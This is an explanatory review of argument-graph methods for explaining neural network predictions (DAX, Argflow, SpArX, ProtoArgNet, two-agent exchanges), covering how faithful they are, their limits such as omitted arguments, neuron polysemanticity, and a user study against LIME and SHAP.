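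The dark slices are visible before any click, so clicking a chart reveals less than clicking a word cloud does. This interface makes an input's net effect hard to see. With seven active hidden units, the defendant's age group has an argument in each of seven charts. To tell whether age counted for or against the prediction, a user has to combine all seven arguments, accounting for whether each unit supports or attacks the output.

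The colours also change meaning from one interface to another:

| Colour | News article | Heatmap on a photograph | Recidivism network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Attack | Strongest support | Attack |
| Green | Support | Middling support | Support |
| Blue | Not used | Weakest support | Critical support |

Someone who had learned the colours from the news display would read the heatmap almost backwards, taking the pixels that most strongly support "electric guitar" as evidence against it. The photograph's screen is also inconsistent within itself, because its arrows use green for any support. A single-colour heatmap that varied only in brightness would avoid the problem.

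### Argflow

Albini and colleagues wrote separate code for each network. *Argflow*, a toolkit by the four DAX authors and six others, turns the method into reusable software, with a Python library that computes explanations and a web portal that displays them.

The central component of the Argflow library is *GAFExtractor*, which combines four functions that a programmer can swap independently. The first selects the parts of the network and the influences between them, the second labels each relation, the third gives the strengths, and the fourth visualises the nodes. The programmer passes in a model and an input and gets back the argument graph with a picture attached to each node. The portal then presents the result as either a graph or a conversation.

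Argflow's *Chi*, the part that makes the pictures, can show two images of the same filter side by side: an activation maximisation image of what the filter responds to most strongly in general, and a Grad-CAM map of where it mattered in the current photograph. Showing both is useful because one image might contradict a guess based on the other. If the general image looks like fur and the Grad-CAM map highlights a carpet, the user knows that "fur" is too narrow a name for the filter.

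In an example from the toolkit's poster, VGG16 labels a photograph "diaper". Several of the last-layer convolutional filters shown in the graph pick out parts of the baby in the photograph. The label is correct, but the filters suggest that the network partly recognises diapers by the babies who wear them, which could make it miss a diaper on a shelf. Clicking can't confirm this, because every click reveals more about the same photograph. The user would have to try a picture of a baby without a diaper, or of a diaper without a baby.

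A second example uses a chatbot to explain the label "tiger", with the same layer and the same kind of picture. The chatbot suits someone with a particular question, but it makes filters harder to compare because they may appear several replies apart. In a graph, the user can see at a glance that one filter is twice the size of another.

A third example has two hidden levels, with filters from VGG16's tenth convolutional layer feeding filters from its last. A user can follow a prediction down two steps, with another set of filters to name at each step. *Argflow* leaves open which pictures and layouts work best, and how to extend the method to transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

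The portal can import some kinds of model and generate explanations through menus, but according to Argflow, a graphical interface can't support every configuration. For unusual ones, someone has to write a short Python program first. The person who clicks through the finished graph will often depend on a programmer's choices that the screen doesn't show.

### How long the user waits

Most of the computing happens before anyone asks for an explanation. Albini and colleagues timed their three versions on one consumer graphics card. For photographs, drawing the filters' pictures took longest, at roughly two and a half hours. For news, their timings imply that making the word clouds takes about 17 minutes, because each of 20 filters needs a prediction and a backward pass on each of 1,000 articles, and the two steps together take about 52 milliseconds.

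| Version | One-off preparation | One explanation |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | About 17 minutes | About 1 second |
| Photographs | About two and a half hours | 4.35 seconds |
| Recidivism | Almost none | Under 1 millisecond |

The time for one explanation grows in proportion to the number of nodes. VGG16 is slowest mainly because it has 512 filters, each of which needs its own backward pass of about 8 milliseconds. Retraining the network changes its filters, so the clouds or pictures have to be made again.

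A click doesn't have to cause any of these delays, because the program only has to redraw a finished tree. This is an advantage over interfaces that let users alter the input, which must compute at least a new prediction after each change.

### What the screen leaves out

The simplest way for the display to mislead is by omission. Suppose the news screen shows supporters with strengths 3, 2 and 2 and attackers with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A user who compares the clouds would find a balance of 5 in favour. If ten smaller, hidden filters each attack the class with strength 0.4, the real score is only 1, even though every cloud on the screen is accurate. Because the strengths add up, the designer could fix this with one extra bubble, labelled "ten other attackers, 4 in total".

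Choosing the same number of supporters and attackers makes every prediction look evenly contested, even when 15 filters support the class and three barely oppose it. The sizes of the clouds partly correct this impression, but only among the clouds on the screen.

A user may click every cloud on the screen and still not find out why a word is highlighted. If the highlighting shown before any click adds up a word's strengths through every filter, as its definition suggests, a word can be bright because of a filter that the display omits.

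The guitar display leaves out far more. It shows eight filters that support "electric guitar" and omits at least 22 others. The tree contains 1,472,224 arguments, and each filter can contribute at most 50,176, one per pixel, so the tree must include at least 30 supporting filters.

The image display also shows no attackers, because the image version has no attack relation. That is reasonable for a heatmap but riskier in a diagram presented as an argument. People learn from the news display to expect red arrows where something counts against the label, so a screen with only green arrows looks as if nothing in the network counted against the prediction. The probability of 80.23 per cent is the only sign that the network gave some weight to other labels. A line of text stating that the image version doesn't compute attackers would prevent this mistake.

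### One picture for a unit with several meanings

A word cloud or synthetic picture encourages people to give a filter one name, such as "military terms" or "guitar strings". For years, many interpretability researchers thought that a single name usually didn't fit a neuron. Their most famous example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate a network's activations into a larger set of cleaner features.

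If the older view holds for the news classifier, a filter might respond to both military phrases and recipes. Its cloud would show the phrases that trigger the strongest responses, which could all be military. The screen might then show a cooking article with an attacker whose cloud contains only military phrases.

Nick Cammarata helped establish the older view but now rejects it, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic examples. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which hardly any last-layer neurons had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to network design, keeping the training data and model size the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons were then easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories without mixing unrelated things. For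 example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one had several.

This is encouraging for modern image classifiers, but less so for the guitar display. The display takes all its filters from the last convolutional layer of VGG16, which dates from the same period as InceptionV1 and lacks the later improvements. According to Cammarata, the older designs went wrong in their late layers. The news classifier has 20 filters to cover four topics. The result for small networks suggests that these filters would respond to broad themes, but Cammarata tested image classifiers and language models, not small text classifiers.

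Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models explain much of the change, but the share also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". A researcher who watched it develop would see natural growth from a single starting point, but a user who clicked on a cloud full of "iy" and found "do it yourself" highlighted would take it for an error.

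Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also studied language models. They separated what makes a neuron fire from what it then contributes to the output, a distinction that a single label blurs. They accept that a neuron may fire on unrelated inputs, but they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John".

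A word cloud is a description of that kind, because it shows what activates a filter. The arrow from the cloud to the class shows the filter's contribution, and in the news classifier the arrow is fairly reliable. The filters' activations are never negative, so apart from any adjustment for biases, the sign of one weight determines whether a filter supports or attacks "Business". If a filter responds to both military phrases and recipes and attacks "Business", it does so whichever of them activated it. A user who misreads its cloud can still tell from the arrow that the filter counts against "Business", but will be wrong about why.

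Clicking is most useful for this sort of filter, because the highlighted phrase shows whether a battle or a recipe triggered it. Clicking helps less with photographs, because it shows where the filter responded, but the user still has to guess what it responded to in that part of the image.

A display that concentrates on strong arguments may also avoid some of the worst labels. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in another language model have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest, though some are "genuinely polysemantic". The more strongly a neuron fired, the more it mattered to the model and the more precisely they could describe it. A judge model could tell from a written description alone whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy against random text. But a DAX ranks filters by activation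 combined with weight, so a filter that fires weakly can still reach the screen if its weight is large. Its cloud, which shows the phrases that activate it most, would then be a poor guide to the phrase that activated it weakly.

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a person could read only a few of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe language models as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, so a graph doesn't need a sparse autoencoder just to stay compact. But the number of neurons can still be large. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active for each token, or piece of text, to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in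 the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

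## Making the graph small without misrepresenting the network

Hiding weak arguments makes a display readable but doesn't shrink the tree behind it. Researchers have also tried to make the graph itself smaller, by merging hidden units that behave alike or by training classifiers that need few arguments. A smaller graph can stop matching the network, so most of this work measures faithfulness in some way. These measures differ a lot in which errors they would catch.

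### Deep-fidelity

A common requirement is that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. Albini and colleagues object that a network can reach the same output in different ways. To check, they made pairs of near-identical inputs for each of their networks by translating texts into French and back, adding random noise to photographs, or changing one fact about each defendant. They counted two outputs as similar if the predicted probability changed by less than 5 per cent.

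They then compared the two lists of hidden activations in each pair by adding up the differences and dividing by the lists' average total. In the three-input network from earlier, for example, hidden units A and B have activations of 2 and 1, so the output is 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2. Another input could give activations of 2.4 and 1.6 and the same output, since 1.5 × 2.4 − 1.6 = 2. The differences add up to 1 and the average total is 3.5, so the hidden activations differ by 29 per cent. In the real networks, the average difference ranged from 19.2 to 41.3 per cent.

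An explanation that stayed the same across such a pair would hide a change inside the network. Albini and colleagues therefore proposed deep-fidelity, which requires similar explanations only when the hidden activations are also similar. They set the limit at a 20 per cent difference. Adding this condition reduced the average difference between the strengths of the hidden arguments by 32.2 to 55.8 per cent.

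This shows that DAX is consistent, as expected. In the recidivism network, a hidden unit's strength is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight, so similar activations almost guarantee similar strengths. The same is true of the text classifier, apart from its biases. A badly wrong explanation could also pass this test. If a bug swapped every support with an attack, the figures would be the same, because strengths have no sign.

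To test causal correctness, a researcher would change the network instead of comparing two of its runs. They would switch off a filter the graph marks as a strong supporter and check whether the class score falls by about the filter's strength. The text classifier's filters would pass, because they feed the class score directly. In VGG16, three more layers lie between the filters and the score, so the outcome is much less certain. Deep-fidelity also compares all the hidden arguments at once, so it doesn't test whether the few shown are a fair selection.

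### Neurons as weighted arguments

A DAX describes one prediction and can't compute new ones. If a researcher merged ten hidden units into one, the tree couldn't be used to calculate what the merged unit does. The correspondence Potyka proved is more useful here because it gives an argument graph that computes predictions itself. The correspondence covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks where each layer feeds only the next.

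Every neuron becomes an argument and every connection becomes a relation. A positive weight means support and a negative weight means attack. The neuron's bias determines the argument's starting strength, or base score, β. The final strength of an argument *a* is:

*s*(*a*) = φ(φ⁻¹(β(*a*)) + Σ *w*(*b*, *a*) × *s*(*b*))

The sum covers every argument *b* that attacks or supports *a*. φ is the activation function, and its inverse, φ⁻¹, recovers the bias from the base score. Potyka uses the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

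For example, a neuron with a bias of 0 has a base score of 0.5. If it has a supporter with strength 1 and weight 2, and an attacker with strength 0.5 and weight −1, the sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and φ(1.5) is about 0.82. The network does the same calculation, so the argument's strength is the neuron's activation. *Deep Arguing* (2026) still uses this rule.

These strengths differ in meaning from those in a DAX, where an argument's strength is its contribution to the output. Here, a neuron with an activation of 0.9 and an outgoing weight of 0.01 is a strong argument with almost no influence. Drawing stronger arguments as larger bubbles would mislead people unless the arrows were also drawn in proportion to their weights.

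*SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) extended the correspondence to other activation functions, including ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. For ReLU, the translation loses negative biases. A neuron with a bias of −1 gets a base score of zero, so if its inputs contribute 3, its activation is 2 but the argument's strength is 3. Adding an argument that is always on, with a weight equal to the bias, would correct this.

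### Merging units that behave alike

The translated graph is as big as the network, so SpArX shrinks the network first. It runs a dataset through the network and records every hidden unit's activation for every input. The distance between two units is the square root of the summed squared differences between their activations. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then divides the units in each hidden layer into as many groups as the researcher chooses. SpArX does not group the inputs or outputs.

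Ayoobi and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has four hidden units with these activations:

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units 1 and 3 are 0.1 apart, while units 1 and 2 are about 2.9 apart. K-means with two groups therefore puts unit 1 with unit 3 and unit 2 with unit 4. The small graph then has one argument for "the second input without the first" and one for "the first input without the second", and both support the output.

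Next, SpArX gives each group a bias and weights. The bias is the average of the old biases. The weight from group *C*₁ to group *C*₂ is:

*w*(*C*₁, *C*₂) = Σ (over *i* in *C*₁) of the average (over *j* in *C*₂) of *w*ᵢⱼ

SpArX averages weights over the receiving units because one unit now replaces several similar ones. It adds weights over the sending units because the merged unit must supply their combined contribution. Suppose units 1 and 3 have outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.25. For the input 0, 1, they contribute 0.51 + 0.45 = 0.96 to the output. The merged unit has an activation of 1.75 and a weight of 0.55, so it contributes 0.9625. Finally, SpArX translates the smaller network into an argument graph.

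This gives a global explanation, one graph for all inputs. To explain a single prediction, SpArX makes random variations of the input and adjusts the merged weights to fit the original units' activations on those variations. As in LIME, the variations closest to the input have the most influence on the fit.

Ayoobi and colleagues measure two kinds of unfaithfulness. Input-output unfaithfulness is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs of the original and smaller networks. Structural unfaithfulness also includes the squared difference between each original hidden unit and the merged unit that replaced it. A score of zero is perfect on both measures, but neither has a maximum, so the scores are useful only for comparing methods on the same data.

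They compared SpArX with HAP, a pruning method that removes the parameters to which the network is least sensitive. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units, and these are the results for global explanations after 80 per cent compression, which leaves SpArX with 10 units per layer:

| | Iris flowers | Breast cancer | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output, HAP | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Input-output, SpArX | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
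| Structural, HAP | 3.00 | 116.20 | 1.20 |
| Structural, SpArX | 0.02 | 2.34 | 0.05 |

The gap is large, but Ayoobi and colleagues tested HAP without the retraining that normally follows pruning and that HAP usually relies on. They skipped it because they wanted to explain the original network.

For single predictions at 80 per cent compression, SpArX's input-output unfaithfulness was 0.071 for iris flowers, 0.016 for breast cancer and 0.008 for COMPAS, against LIME's 0.321, 0.162 and 0.022. On 15 networks trained to predict forest cover type, with up to five hidden layers of 500 units, SpArX's unfaithfulness never exceeded 0.0064, while LIME's was between 0.24 and 0.37. The comparison isn't very even, because LIME fits a linear model, whereas SpArX still has 100 units in each hidden layer of the largest network, far more than anyone could click through. SpArX also took 3.3 seconds per explanation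 on that network, compared with 0.16 for LIME.

More seriously, both measures can miss the loss of an entire disagreement between units. SpArX groups units by their activations and ignores their outgoing weights. Suppose two units always have the same activation, but one supports the output with weight 2 and the other attacks it with weight −2. SpArX merges them and adds the weights, which gives zero. The output doesn't change and the merged unit's activation matches both originals, so the merge doesn't increase either measure of unfaithfulness. But the graph has lost a supporter and an attacker, which it was meant to show. Clustering on outgoing weights as well as activations would keep such units apart.

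Ayoobi and colleagues also define "cognitive complexity", which multiplies together the number of merged units in each hidden layer. Reducing two layers of 50 units to 10 units each lowers the score from 2,500 to 100. The score counts the routes from an input to an output, and 100 routes are still a lot for a user to click through. Despite the measure's name, Ayoobi and colleagues did not test it with people and left human studies to future work.

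Ayoobi and colleagues' most readable example uses a COMPAS network with a single hidden layer of 20 units. At 85 per cent compression, three merged units remain, one attacking the prediction of reoffending and two supporting it. They suggest revealing these units step by step as a user asks about them. The three-unit network gave the same classification as the original in 94.6 per cent of cases, so for about one defendant in 19 the graph would explain a prediction the original network didn't make. The drawing also omits connections with low weights, and the faithfulness scores don't account for this omission.

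One of the supporters responds to a record of violent reoffending, and Ayoobi and colleagues report that everyone in the data with this record did reoffend within two years. This fact about the data makes the argument sound sensible, but it doesn't show that the original network relied on the feature in the way the graph suggests.

### Deeper networks and single arrows

SpArX groups every layer using activations from the original network. But merging the first layer slightly changes the inputs to the second, and the errors can build up. *ILLC* (Kim and Lee, 2025) instead merges one layer at a time, running the data through each compressed layer and using the new activations to group the next one.

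They tested this on the breast cancer data with nine networks, which had 5, 10 or 20 hidden layers of 100, 200 or 500 units, all at 80 per cent compression. For global explanations, structural unfaithfulness fell in all nine, but by only 0.2 to 9.3 per cent. Input-output unfaithfulness fell most in the network with 10 layers of 100 units, from 0.0337 to 0.0137, and didn't change in three of the others. For single predictions, structural unfaithfulness rose very slightly in two networks. One improvement, from 0.0079 to 0.0044, is a fall of 44 per cent, but Kim and Lee report it as 79 per cent because they divide by the smaller number.

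Even with the correction, error jumped a second time in some layers. Kim and Lee link this to "dead" neurons, whose activations stay near zero. Their method helps with deep networks and takes little compute, but the SpArX results suggest that most of the error in small networks comes from merging too many units.

All these scores compare activations, while a user of the graph mostly looks at which arguments and arrows matter. In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* (2025), Peacock, Mansi and colleagues tested whether SpArX preserves that importance. They scored each argument by how sensitive the output is to the argument's base score, and each attack or support by its average effect on the output across different subsets of the relations. Then they averaged the original graph's scores within each merged group and compared the results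 with the small graph's scores.

Shrinking the graph mostly preserved the arguments' scores. With half the hidden units gone, the two rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.99, and 64 to 73 per cent of the ten most important arguments stayed in the top ten. With 90 per cent gone, about half stayed in the top ten on three datasets and three-quarters on the fourth.

The scores for relations did much worse. Across the four datasets and all levels of compression, between 23 and 62 per cent of the top ten relations stayed in the top ten, typically around 30 per cent, and the losses were this large even with mild compression. These networks had only 2 to 10 units per layer because the relation scores take so long to compute.

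This is a problem for a clickable graph, since clicking an argument reveals the arrows around it. A user could correctly learn that a merged unit matters but be misled about which features drive it. However, the comparison may exaggerate the loss. A merged arrow carries the combined effect of all the arrows it replaces, but Peacock and colleagues compare it with the average of those arrows, which penalizes large groups. They suggest trying other ways of combining the scores.

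They also looked at explanations that show how a network's weights would have to change to produce a different output. They found such a change in the small graph and spread it across the original connections. This reached the desired output in only 2 to 21 per cent of cases, although it usually moved the output in the right direction. Using the result as the starting point for a full search cut the running time by 43 to 87 per cent in larger networks at the highest compression.

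Part of the failure may come from how Peacock and colleagues spread a change in the small graph across the original connections. Suppose an input connects with a weight of 0.5 to a merged unit that stands for two neurons. SpArX averages over receiving units, so each original connection should get about 0.5, but Peacock and colleagues divide by the number of connections and give each one 0.25. Giving each connection about 0.5 might transfer better, but until someone tries it, a user shouldn't assume that a change to the small graph would have the same effect on the real network.

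Neither this study nor Kim and Lee's involved human participants.

### Two agents argue about an image

Merging hidden units works for MLPs on tabular data, but image classifiers have far more units, and a unit's activation varies across the picture. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) uses a few image features as arguments instead of units, and trains two agents to pick them out. The proponent argues for the class that the classifier predicted, and the opponent argues for the class that came second.

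The features come from codebooks, which are lists of typical patterns learned during training. Each class has its own codebook. The classifier turns an image into continuous features, and the method replaces each one with the nearest pattern in the predicted class's codebook. A second classifier learns to imitate the original from these patterns alone.

Each agent is a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the exchange. The agents take turns, each putting forward one pattern at a time from its own codebook. The other agent adds the pattern to those it already has and checks whether its confidence in the predicted class falls. If so, it records the pattern as an attack, and otherwise as a support. The two can therefore disagree about the same pattern, which is why Kori and colleagues call the exchanges "free". In their example, one diner offers pineapple on the pizza as a reason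 to avoid a restaurant, and another takes it as a reason to go.

Reinforcement learning trains the proponent to become more confident in the prediction and the opponent to become less confident. The exchange stops when the agents agree or when new arguments become too similar to old ones. The final graph is small because it has one argument per turn. Every argument points directly at the prediction, so the graph doesn't show how one pattern affects another inside the classifier.

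The agents interact only with each other. A user sees the finished exchange as rows of highlighted image regions but can't question an argument or add one. Kori and colleagues didn't test the exchanges with people.

They did test faithfulness, on photographs of animal and human faces. "Completeness" is the share of images for which the second classifier, given only the patterns from the exchange, matches the original classifier's prediction. "Correctness" is how often the second classifier gives the true label from an image's patterns. The scores for a network called DenseNet-121 were:

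| | Exchanges | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, animals | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Completeness, people | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Correctness, animals | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Correctness, people | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

High completeness is limited evidence that the graph represents the network faithfully, because each class has its own codebook. The proponent's patterns come from the predicted class and the opponent's from the runner-up, so the patterns alone narrow the answer to two classes. The second classifier could do well by recognising which codebook a pattern came from, even if the original classifier never used that part of the image. For people's faces, completeness was 0.97 even when the original classifier was untrained and its predictions were close to guesses.

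Correctness is not really a measure of faithfulness, because it uses the true labels, and a faithful copy would repeat the original classifier's mistakes. Kori and colleagues also trained a classifier on data in which they had randomly switched 10 per cent of the labels. It classified 61 per cent of the human faces correctly, while correctness was 91 per cent. If both figures use the same labels, the second classifier disagreed with the one it was supposed to explain on at least 30 per cent of the images.

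A better test would be to cover the highlighted regions in the photograph and check whether the original classifier's answer changes. This would show whether the classifier depends on the regions the agents chose.

Kori and colleagues also report that, for the DenseNet trained on correct labels, the two agents ended up agreeing on 24 per cent of animal images and 42 per cent of human ones. Training rewards the agents for disagreeing, so agreement isn't a sign of a good explanation. Kori and colleagues take frequent agreement as a sign that the codebooks of different classes overlap, and it was indeed more common with the partly mislabelled data.

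### A classifier with the argument graph built in

The other way to use image features as arguments is to train a classifier that has to reason with them. *ProtoArgNet* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2025) builds on earlier models that classify an image by comparing its parts with prototypes, such as the beak or tail of a particular bird. Since the prototypes are part of the classifier, there is no second model whose output might differ from the classifier's.

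ProtoArgNet first uses an ordinary convolutional network to compute features for each cell in a 7 by 7 grid over the image. It compares every cell with 1,024 prototypes, keeps only the best match for each prototype, and then allows at most one prototype per cell, so at most 49 prototypes can be active for any image. A small MLP, which works with whole grids instead of single numbers, combines them into one grid for each class, called a super-prototype. The class score is the sum of the cells in this grid, so positive cells count for the class and negative cells count against it.

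The MLP is still too large to read, so Ayoobi and colleagues apply SpArX to it. Their main illustration uses a photograph of a Baird's sparrow whose tail they coloured black. The beak, eye, neck and wing support "Baird's sparrow" and the tail attacks it. The screen shows each prototype as the training image patch that best matches it, so a user can see what the tail was expected to look like.

On a standard set of bird photographs, ProtoArgNet classified 85.4 per cent correctly, compared with 83.6 per cent for the best of eight other prototype models. Reducing the MLP's 400 hidden grids to 24 lowered ProtoArgNet's accuracy only to 85.1 per cent. An average bird photograph activated about 25 prototypes, while the rival model with the fewest used 95. Photographs of cars activated only about 8.

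The models differed most on a test with simple shapes, where the label depended on whether a triangle and a circle were at opposite ends of the same row. ProtoArgNet scored 99.8 per cent and the other models about 50, no better than guessing. The other models detect which prototypes are present but not how they are arranged, so their explanations for this task would have left out the arrangement that determined the label.

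Building the graph into the classifier removes one source of error but not all. The graph doesn't explain how the convolutional network turns the image into features, because the arguments begin after that stage. In a deep convolutional network, a cell's features can depend on areas well outside the cell, so a patch that shows a beak may represent more than the beak. The graph can still be large, since 25 active prototypes and 24 merged grids could have 600 arrows between those two levels alone. ProtoArgNet also can't explain a classifier that someone already uses, because they would have to replace that classifier with ProtoArgNet.

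Ayoobi and colleagues imagine a radiologist who sees that part of a brain scan counts against one type of tumour but in favour of another, and decides to look again. This would be a good use of attacking arguments, but it is hypothetical. They assess how easy the explanations are to understand by counting active prototypes and discussing examples, and report no study of radiologists or other users.

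## Whether people can read the arguments

A small, faithful graph helps only someone who can read it. The papers on SpArX, ProtoArgNet and the arguing agents didn't test whether people could, but Albini and colleagues did for their news display. They recruited 72 people, mostly laypeople, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for short online tasks. Among them, 96 per cent had no experience of language processing, and fewer than 12 per cent claimed expertise in machine learning, neural networks or explanation methods.

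Albini and colleagues chose the news dataset over their others partly because sorting articles by topic takes no special knowledge, whereas judging criminal records does. The news dataset also has four topics, so it is a harder test than the film reviews, which have only two labels.

### Five tasks

For the tests of comprehension, Albini and colleagues took the graph apart and asked about one or two pieces at a time.

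| What people saw | What they chose | Right answers | Right by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word cloud | One of four topics | Over 97% | 25% or more |
| One word cloud and four phrases | The phrase that fits the cloud | 65.5% | 25% |
| The strongest supporter and attacker, without the article | One of four topics | Over 80% | 25% |
| One phrase, without a cloud | One of four topics | Over 96% | 25% or more |
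| One phrase and its cloud | Which of two words fits the cloud | 85% | 50% |

In the single-cloud task, a topic counted as correct if the cloud's filter was among the strongest 20 per cent for that topic, about four of the 20. A filter can be that strong for two topics, in which case either answer was correct and a guess would succeed half the time. Even so, a score of 97 per cent leaves little doubt that people could identify a cloud's subject.

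Participants found it much harder to match a phrase to a cloud. Of the five tasks, this is the closest to what a user does after a click, when the display highlights a phrase and the user has to see why it activated the filter. One of the four phrases was the one the filter had selected from an article. The other three activated the filter more weakly than about 99 per cent of a sample of training articles did. Albini and colleagues consider 65.5 per cent a good result, because guessing gives 25 per cent and the task isn't trivial for laypeople. But if everyone who didn't recognise the match guessed at random, people recognised it only about 54 per cent of the time. The wrong options also didn't include any phrases that activate a filter moderately, which are common in real articles.

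The gap between 97 and 65.5 per cent matters because there are 20 filters for only four topics, so several probably serve the same topic. Someone who can tell that a cloud is about finance, but not which financial phrases it stands for, will struggle to tell those filters apart. For that person, the middle of the graph shows little more than that finance words count towards Business, which a flat list of highlighted words would also show.

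### The supporter, the attacker and the missing comparison

Albini and colleagues tested whether people could work out a prediction from hidden units alone. They hid the article and showed participants the hidden units that were the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker of the predicted class. They then added the next strongest supporter and attacker, up to four of each, and asked at every step which class the participant would predict. Participants named the right class in over 80 per cent of cases after seeing only the first pair. They conclude that even partial information about the hidden units gives strong insight into the network.

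Participants in the single-cloud task could already name a cloud's topic almost every time, so here they may have ignored the attacker and named the supporter's topic. An attacker could help in principle. If the supporting cloud contained both company names and software terms, for example, it might suggest either business or technology, and an attacking cloud full of computing terms would point to business. But no group saw only the supporter, so the experiment can't show whether the attacker helped, made no difference or confused people. That's a pity, because attacks are a large part of what an argument graph adds to a list of reasons in favour.

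The task also differs from predicting how the classifier will label a new article, and a person could score perfectly without being able to do that. The clouds appeared on the screen because they supported or attacked the prediction, so showing them revealed much of the answer.

### Agreement with common sense

Albini and colleagues describe the last two tasks in the table as tests of whether the graph agrees with human judgement. In one, people saw a phrase that had strongly activated a filter and chose a topic for it, without seeing the filter's cloud. Over 96 per cent of answers matched a topic that the phrase strongly supported. This suggests that the network relied on sensible phrases in these articles. It is weaker evidence about the explanation, because anyone who reads newspapers can assign a phrase about share prices to business without a graph.

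In the other test, people saw a phrase with its cloud and chose between the phrase's strongest supporter and strongest attacker of the filter. They chose the supporter in 85 per cent of answers. Allowing for guesses, they recognised it about 70 per cent of the time. The finished display uses colours to show which words are supporters and which are attackers, and the result suggests that these colours would usually make sense to people.

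Users do have to work out how the colours combine. A green word that feeds a red arrow counts against the prediction, as the clicked view of the three-input network showed. None of the five tasks covered a two-step route like this one, although such routes make the explanation deep. The tasks also didn't cover a feature of the news display that lets users click a word in the article to see which clouds it feeds and how strongly.

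### Only confident predictions

Every article in the experiments had a predicted probability above 0.95, and three of the five tasks explicitly used only correct predictions. The "Business" article, at about 0.65, wouldn't have qualified.

They used the cut-off because when people find the explanation of a doubtful prediction implausible, the fault could lie with the explanation or with the network. A poor classifier may have poor reasons, and even a good explanation of them would look strange. The network's reasons are more likely to be sensible when its predictions are confident, so any trouble people have is then more likely to come from the explanation.

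This is a reasonable way to start, but it makes the tasks easier and the scores harder to interpret. When the network's reasons are sensible, a person can use common sense to give the same answer as the network without having learned anything about it. Suppose a filter had learned to treat a news agency's name as a sign of business news because most of that agency's articles in the training data were about companies. Its cloud would be full of the agency's name, and someone asked to choose a topic for it would have to guess. Yet a user would want an explanation to expose exactly this sort of filter.

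The cut-off also means that the study can't show whether the graph helps people catch mistakes. The classifier labelled 90.14 per cent of its 7,600 test articles correctly, which leaves about 750 errors that a study of error-catching could use. Some of them would fall below the 0.95 cut-off, but such a study wouldn't need the cut-off.

Users who read the clouds correctly might still miss such errors. For example, the classifier might wrongly label an article about a football club selling shares to pay its debts as "Sports". The strongest supporting arguments might be clouds of team names and words from match reports. A user could identify every cloud correctly, see that the article mentions a team, and accept the label. They would catch the mistake only if they also noticed that the clouds had little to do with the article's main point.

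### Ratings against LIME and SHAP

Albini and colleagues gave each participant an article, its predicted class with the classifier's confidence, and three explanations in varying order: a plain chart of the class probabilities, a DAX, and either a LIME or a SHAP explanation in the standard format of its software library. Participants judged whether each explanation was easy to understand, gave insight into how the network worked inside, inspired trust and looked appealing. They answered "no", "somewhat" or "yes", scored as 0, 5 and 10.

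DAX did better than both rivals on insight and appearance, and better than SHAP on trust. The p-values give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if people really had no preference:

| DAX compared with | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Insight into the network | p < 0.004 | p < 0.006 |
| Trust | p = 0.32 | p < 0.002 |
| Visual appeal | p far below 0.001 | p below 0.02 |

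Testing against two other methods on four criteria makes eight comparisons, so one may look significant by chance. A cautious correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by eight, which gives about 0.006. Both insight results and the trust result against SHAP are still significant at that threshold.

The evidence on ease of understanding is less clear. In their introduction, Albini and colleagues list it among the advantages of DAX over LIME and SHAP. They plot its average ratings, but their discussion of the results gives p-values only for the other three criteria. This rating probably matters most for a display that requires people to interpret word clouds, and a small or uncertain difference on it would not be surprising.

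The insight result is solid but was almost guaranteed. Only the DAX has a middle layer, so people who notice it can say "yes" to insight without understanding what the layer contains. Albini and colleagues call the result expected. People may also feel they have gained insight when they haven't, and participants in this part of the study didn't have to answer any questions about the network that would reveal the difference.

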